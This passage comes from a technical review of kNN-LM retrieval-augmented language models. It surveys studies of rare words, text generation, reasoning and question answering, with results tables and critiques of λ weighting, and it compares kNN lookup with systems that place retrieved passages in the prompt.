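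A fact can also be rare even if its tokens are common. "Carmen" may be fairly common in a datastore even if few sentences connect it with Bizet. Nishida and colleagues also grouped predictions by how often the preceding three tokens occurred together, and found no special advantage for rare contexts. But three tokens can't identify most facts, so the lookup may still help with some rare ones.

### Rare words in grammar tests

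Liu and Kim tested a different kind of rarity by comparing sentence pairs made of common words with pairs made of rare ones. Each pair had one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical one, and they counted how often a model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The pairs covered subject–verb agreement, questions with words like "who" and "what", and relative clauses. They tested GPT-2 XL and the small model trained on child-directed speech. Each cell gives the percentage correct without the lookup, then with it.

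| Construction | GPT-2 XL, common words | GPT-2 XL, rare words | Small model, common words | Small model, rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 96 → 95 | 71 → 83 | 91 → 90 | 60 → 76 |
| Questions | 93 → 93 | 69 → 74 | 92 → 88 | 61 → 70 |
| Relative clauses | 89 → 95 | 41 → 70 | 88 → 89 | 48 → 65 |

The lookup narrowed the gap between common and rare words in every case but never closed it. For the small model, accuracy on rare words rose by 14 points on average (95% interval 11.5 to 16.6), while the change for common words was indistinguishable from zero. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Liu and Kim chose the main settings partly for how well they worked on rare words.

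This result need not contradict those on rare tokens, because a lookup can apparently help with a common token after a rare word even if it can't find the rare word itself. In the pair "The ocelots near the river are asleep" and "The ocelots near the river is asleep", the rare word appears in both sentences, and the lookup only has to favour "are" over "is". Stored sentences with other plural subjects can help it do that. Predicting "ocelots" would require a stored entry that continued with "ocelots".

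Liu and Kim's further tests support this reading. The benefit for rare words depended mainly on whether the retrieved sentences had the same grammatical structure. Randomly chosen sentences with the right structure helped more than the most similar ones without it. Searching with word vectors that represent meaning but not word order mostly left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Sixteen neighbours worked better than 1,024 in all six rare-word tests, although 1,024 is the usual choice for lowering perplexity.

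### Perplexity and generated text

Perplexity measures how much probability a model gives to text a person wrote. During generation, the model draws tokens from its own distribution and continues from those tokens, so a model with lower perplexity doesn't necessarily generate better text.

Suppose the true token has a base probability of 0.001 and the neighbours give it 0.4. With λ = 0.25, the blended probability is about 0.10, and the loss falls by 4.6, enough to offset 16 complete misses. But when generating text, the model would still choose a different token nine times out of ten, while the misses keep their full effect. Drawing from the blended distribution is equivalent to drawing from the neighbours a quarter of the time and from the base model otherwise, so about 64 tokens in a 256-token passage would come from the neighbours, however poor the matches were.

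*kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect with three systems: a version of GPT-2 small trained further on WikiText-103, the original kNN-LM, and TRIME, whose training shapes the keys for retrieval. Each system continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, generating 256 tokens from a 128-token prompt. Each table cell gives the result without the datastore, then with it.

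| Measure | GPT-2 small | Original kNN-LM | TRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on human text (lower is better) | 14.8 → 12.6 | 18.0 → 16.1 | 17.0 → 15.5 |
| MAUVE, similarity to human text overall (higher is better) | 77.7 → 79.2 | 89.5 → 90.7 | 90.6 → 87.3 |
| GPT-3's perplexity on the generated text (lower is better) | 13.1 → 14.8 | 20.4 → 28.9 | 22.2 → 23.8 |
| Names shared with the real continuation (higher is better) | 14.2 → 13.1 | 12.1 → 9.8 | 11.3 → 9.8 |

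All three systems improved perplexity on human text, but their generated text did not consistently improve. GPT-3's higher perplexity on the generated text may be partly because that text was less repetitive and so harder to predict. The scores for names are a more serious problem, because the datastore was supposed to help with names.

Human judges saw no difference either. Three professional English teachers and editors compared 45 pairs of continuations from GPT-2 small, with and without the datastore, and preferred the plain model's 51% of the time. With so few judgements, the comparison could have missed a real preference of several percentage points either way. The text was also poor with and without the datastore. In one continuation, the plain model had a person born in 1584 still alive in 1742. Better base models might have made the comparison more sensitive.

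Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the result. The lookup raised the probability of the true token at only 42% of positions and lowered it at the rest. As the text grew longer, the neighbours' probabilities also spread over more tokens, faster than the base model's did. This is probably because the queries come increasingly from the model's own writing, which resembles the stored text less and less. Early errors can then lead to worse neighbours and further errors.

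The λ that minimises perplexity is not necessarily the best one for generating text. When Wang and colleagues varied λ, a different value gave the best MAUVE score.

### Questions and reasoning

*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2025) tested three larger base models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on 20 tasks with two datastores. The first has 610 million tokens and is called Wiki, although nearly three quarters of it is news and less than a quarter is Wikipedia. The second has 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks.

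Each datastore lowered perplexity on its own kind of text and raised it on the other. The textbook datastore lowered Llama-2's perplexity on mathematics from 7.90 to 7.23, while the Wiki datastore raised it to 8.75.

Geng and colleagues divide the tasks into "memory-intensive" ones, such as judging whether a review is positive, and reasoning tasks, such as factual questions, common sense and arithmetic. The table shows averages of their results with the Wiki datastore.

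| Base model | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Nine memory-intensive tasks | Eleven reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.63 → 9.74 | 71.3 → 72.0 | 41.2 → 40.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.70 → 9.32 | 73.4 → 73.5 | 47.4 → 46.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.72 → 9.29 | 73.1 → 72.8 | 47.2 → 46.9 |

The lookup changes every task average by less than a point. It barely helps with the simpler tasks and slightly hurts reasoning, but the drop in reasoning is consistent across the three models. Some individual scores changed more. Llama-2's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 14.8 to 12.1.

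The names of the two groups are misleading. The memory group includes recognising positive reviews, which takes little memory for facts, while the reasoning group includes Natural Questions, whose questions are mostly about facts from Wikipedia. By the original argument, a datastore should have helped with Natural Questions. But when Geng and colleagues tuned λ on examples from it and two other question sets, the best value was close to zero, compared with between 0.09 and 0.22 for three sets of reviews.

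Even some of the successes look accidental. In one example, retrieval from textbooks corrected Llama-2's classification of a film review because passages on statistics and on a theorem contained phrases followed by "positive" and "good".

One of their examples shows why a question with two steps is difficult for a lookup. It asks which two rivers meet in the town where Copsi went to live after becoming earl of Northumbria, and the prompt ends with "The two rivers are". To answer, the system has to find that Copsi lived in York and then that York stands where the Ouse meets the Foss. The search returned three kinds of neighbour:

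- A sentence about Copsi's return to York resembles the question closely. But a neighbour can only raise the probability of its own next token, and no token in that sentence names a river.
- A sentence about York at the confluence of two rivers continued with "Ouse". It matched because it mentions rivers that meet, not because of Copsi, since the question never mentions York. A sentence about Lyon, where the Rhône meets the Saône, would fit the wording just as well.
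- A sentence about a publisher called Two Rivers Press continued with "founded".

The base model gave "Ouse" a probability of 0.02 and "founded" 0.01. The neighbours gave them 0.04 and 0.15. In an equal blend, "founded" leads by 0.08 to 0.03, and even with λ = 0.1 it leads by 0.024 to 0.022. The datastore held both facts, but the lookup could not use "York" from one to find the other. A model that first wrote "Copsi lived in York" would have the town in its context for the next search, which would split the question into two simpler ones.

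The kNN-LM can fail in a similar way on single-step questions. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the base model correctly answered Tesco. The neighbours included a sentence in which "supermarket giant" preceded "Asda", and the kNN-LM changed the answer to Asda. Another question asked how many instruments there are in a list of three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and the base model correctly answered 11. The neighbours also continued with numbers, but these were 10, 10 and 14, from unrelated problems.

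Geng and colleagues also tested whether better retrieval would solve the problem. They put the test questions and their answers into the datastore, so the right answer was always among the neighbours. The scores without retrieval match those of Llama-3-8B.

| Question set | Perplexity of the answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (multiple choice) | 255.8 → 9.4 | 55.8 → 95.6 |
| Natural Questions | 112.6 → 8.9 | 23.6 → 46.4 |
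| HotpotQA (questions with several steps) | 158.3 → 8.2 | 25.1 → 49.9 |

They conclude that kNN-LMs fail at reasoning even with perfect retrieval, but a simpler explanation may fit the perplexities. With Llama-3, they normally set λ, the weight on the neighbours' prediction, to 0.1. If the neighbours gave all their probability to the right token and the base model gave it almost none, the token's blended probability would be about 0.1, a perplexity of about 10. All three perplexities are just below 10, so the neighbours may have been nearly always right, but with λ too low to outweigh the base model's prediction.

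This would also explain why multiple choice did so much better. An extra 0.1 is usually enough to lift one option above three others, but each token of a written answer has to outscore every other token in the vocabulary. Geng and colleagues don't give the λ for this test, so this is only a guess. If it is right, the test shows the effect of a low fixed λ more than a limit on reasoning.

### Better datastores, weights and readers

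One possible objection to these results is that the datastores were too small and contained the wrong text. Geng and colleagues think a larger web datastore is unlikely to help with reasoning, but they don't rule it out. The best evidence that it could help comes from systems that put retrieved passages in the prompt. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a datastore of 380 billion words, which they built from filtered web pages, textbooks, mathematics, scientific papers and other sources.

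| Passages from | MMLU Pro (hard academic questions) | MATH (competition problems) | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 39.8 | 46.9 | 48.3 |
| Wikipedia | 43.0 | 48.4 | 49.4 |
| Mathematics | 44.1 | 52.7 | 51.6 |
| All sources | 47.7 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| All sources, with improved search and ten passages | 53.1 | 55.9 | 55.1 |

The first four rows are directly comparable because every system with retrieval used the same approximate search and three passages. On the competition problems, retrieving from the mathematics source alone worked better than retrieving from the full collection, so adding sources can displace passages from the relevant one. Better search more than made up for this in the last row, where a larger network rescored the candidates using exact vectors and the model read ten passages.

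Search networks can also learn to find passages that help with reasoning. *ReasonIR* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter network built for this purpose. Using passages it retrieved from a filtered version of Shao and colleagues' datastore raised scores by 3.9 points on MMLU and 7.1 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Another remedy, which takes less compute, is to change the neighbours' weight, λ. If λ depends on the match, it can be near zero where the neighbours are likely to do harm, which is at most positions. This might have helped in the test with the answers in the datastore, where a close match should have had far more than a tenth of the weight. Wang and colleagues suggest it for generation too, but did not try it. No weighting would answer the question about Copsi reliably, though, because the lookup has no way to rank York's rivers above Lyon's.

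A network that reads the retrieved text can connect the two facts. The gains on academic and mathematical questions suggest that reading helps a lot, but those systems also had much better datastores than Geng and colleagues did. The NEST experiments are a closer comparison because both methods used the same search. In those experiments, putting passages in the prompt raised the share of correct answers far more than a kNN lookup did.

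Adding retrieved passages to the model's input can also do harm. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which retrieval failed to help with reasoning tasks or made the results worse. A misleading passage can affect everything the model computes after it, whereas a neighbour with a small fixed weight can shift the probabilities only by a limited amount.
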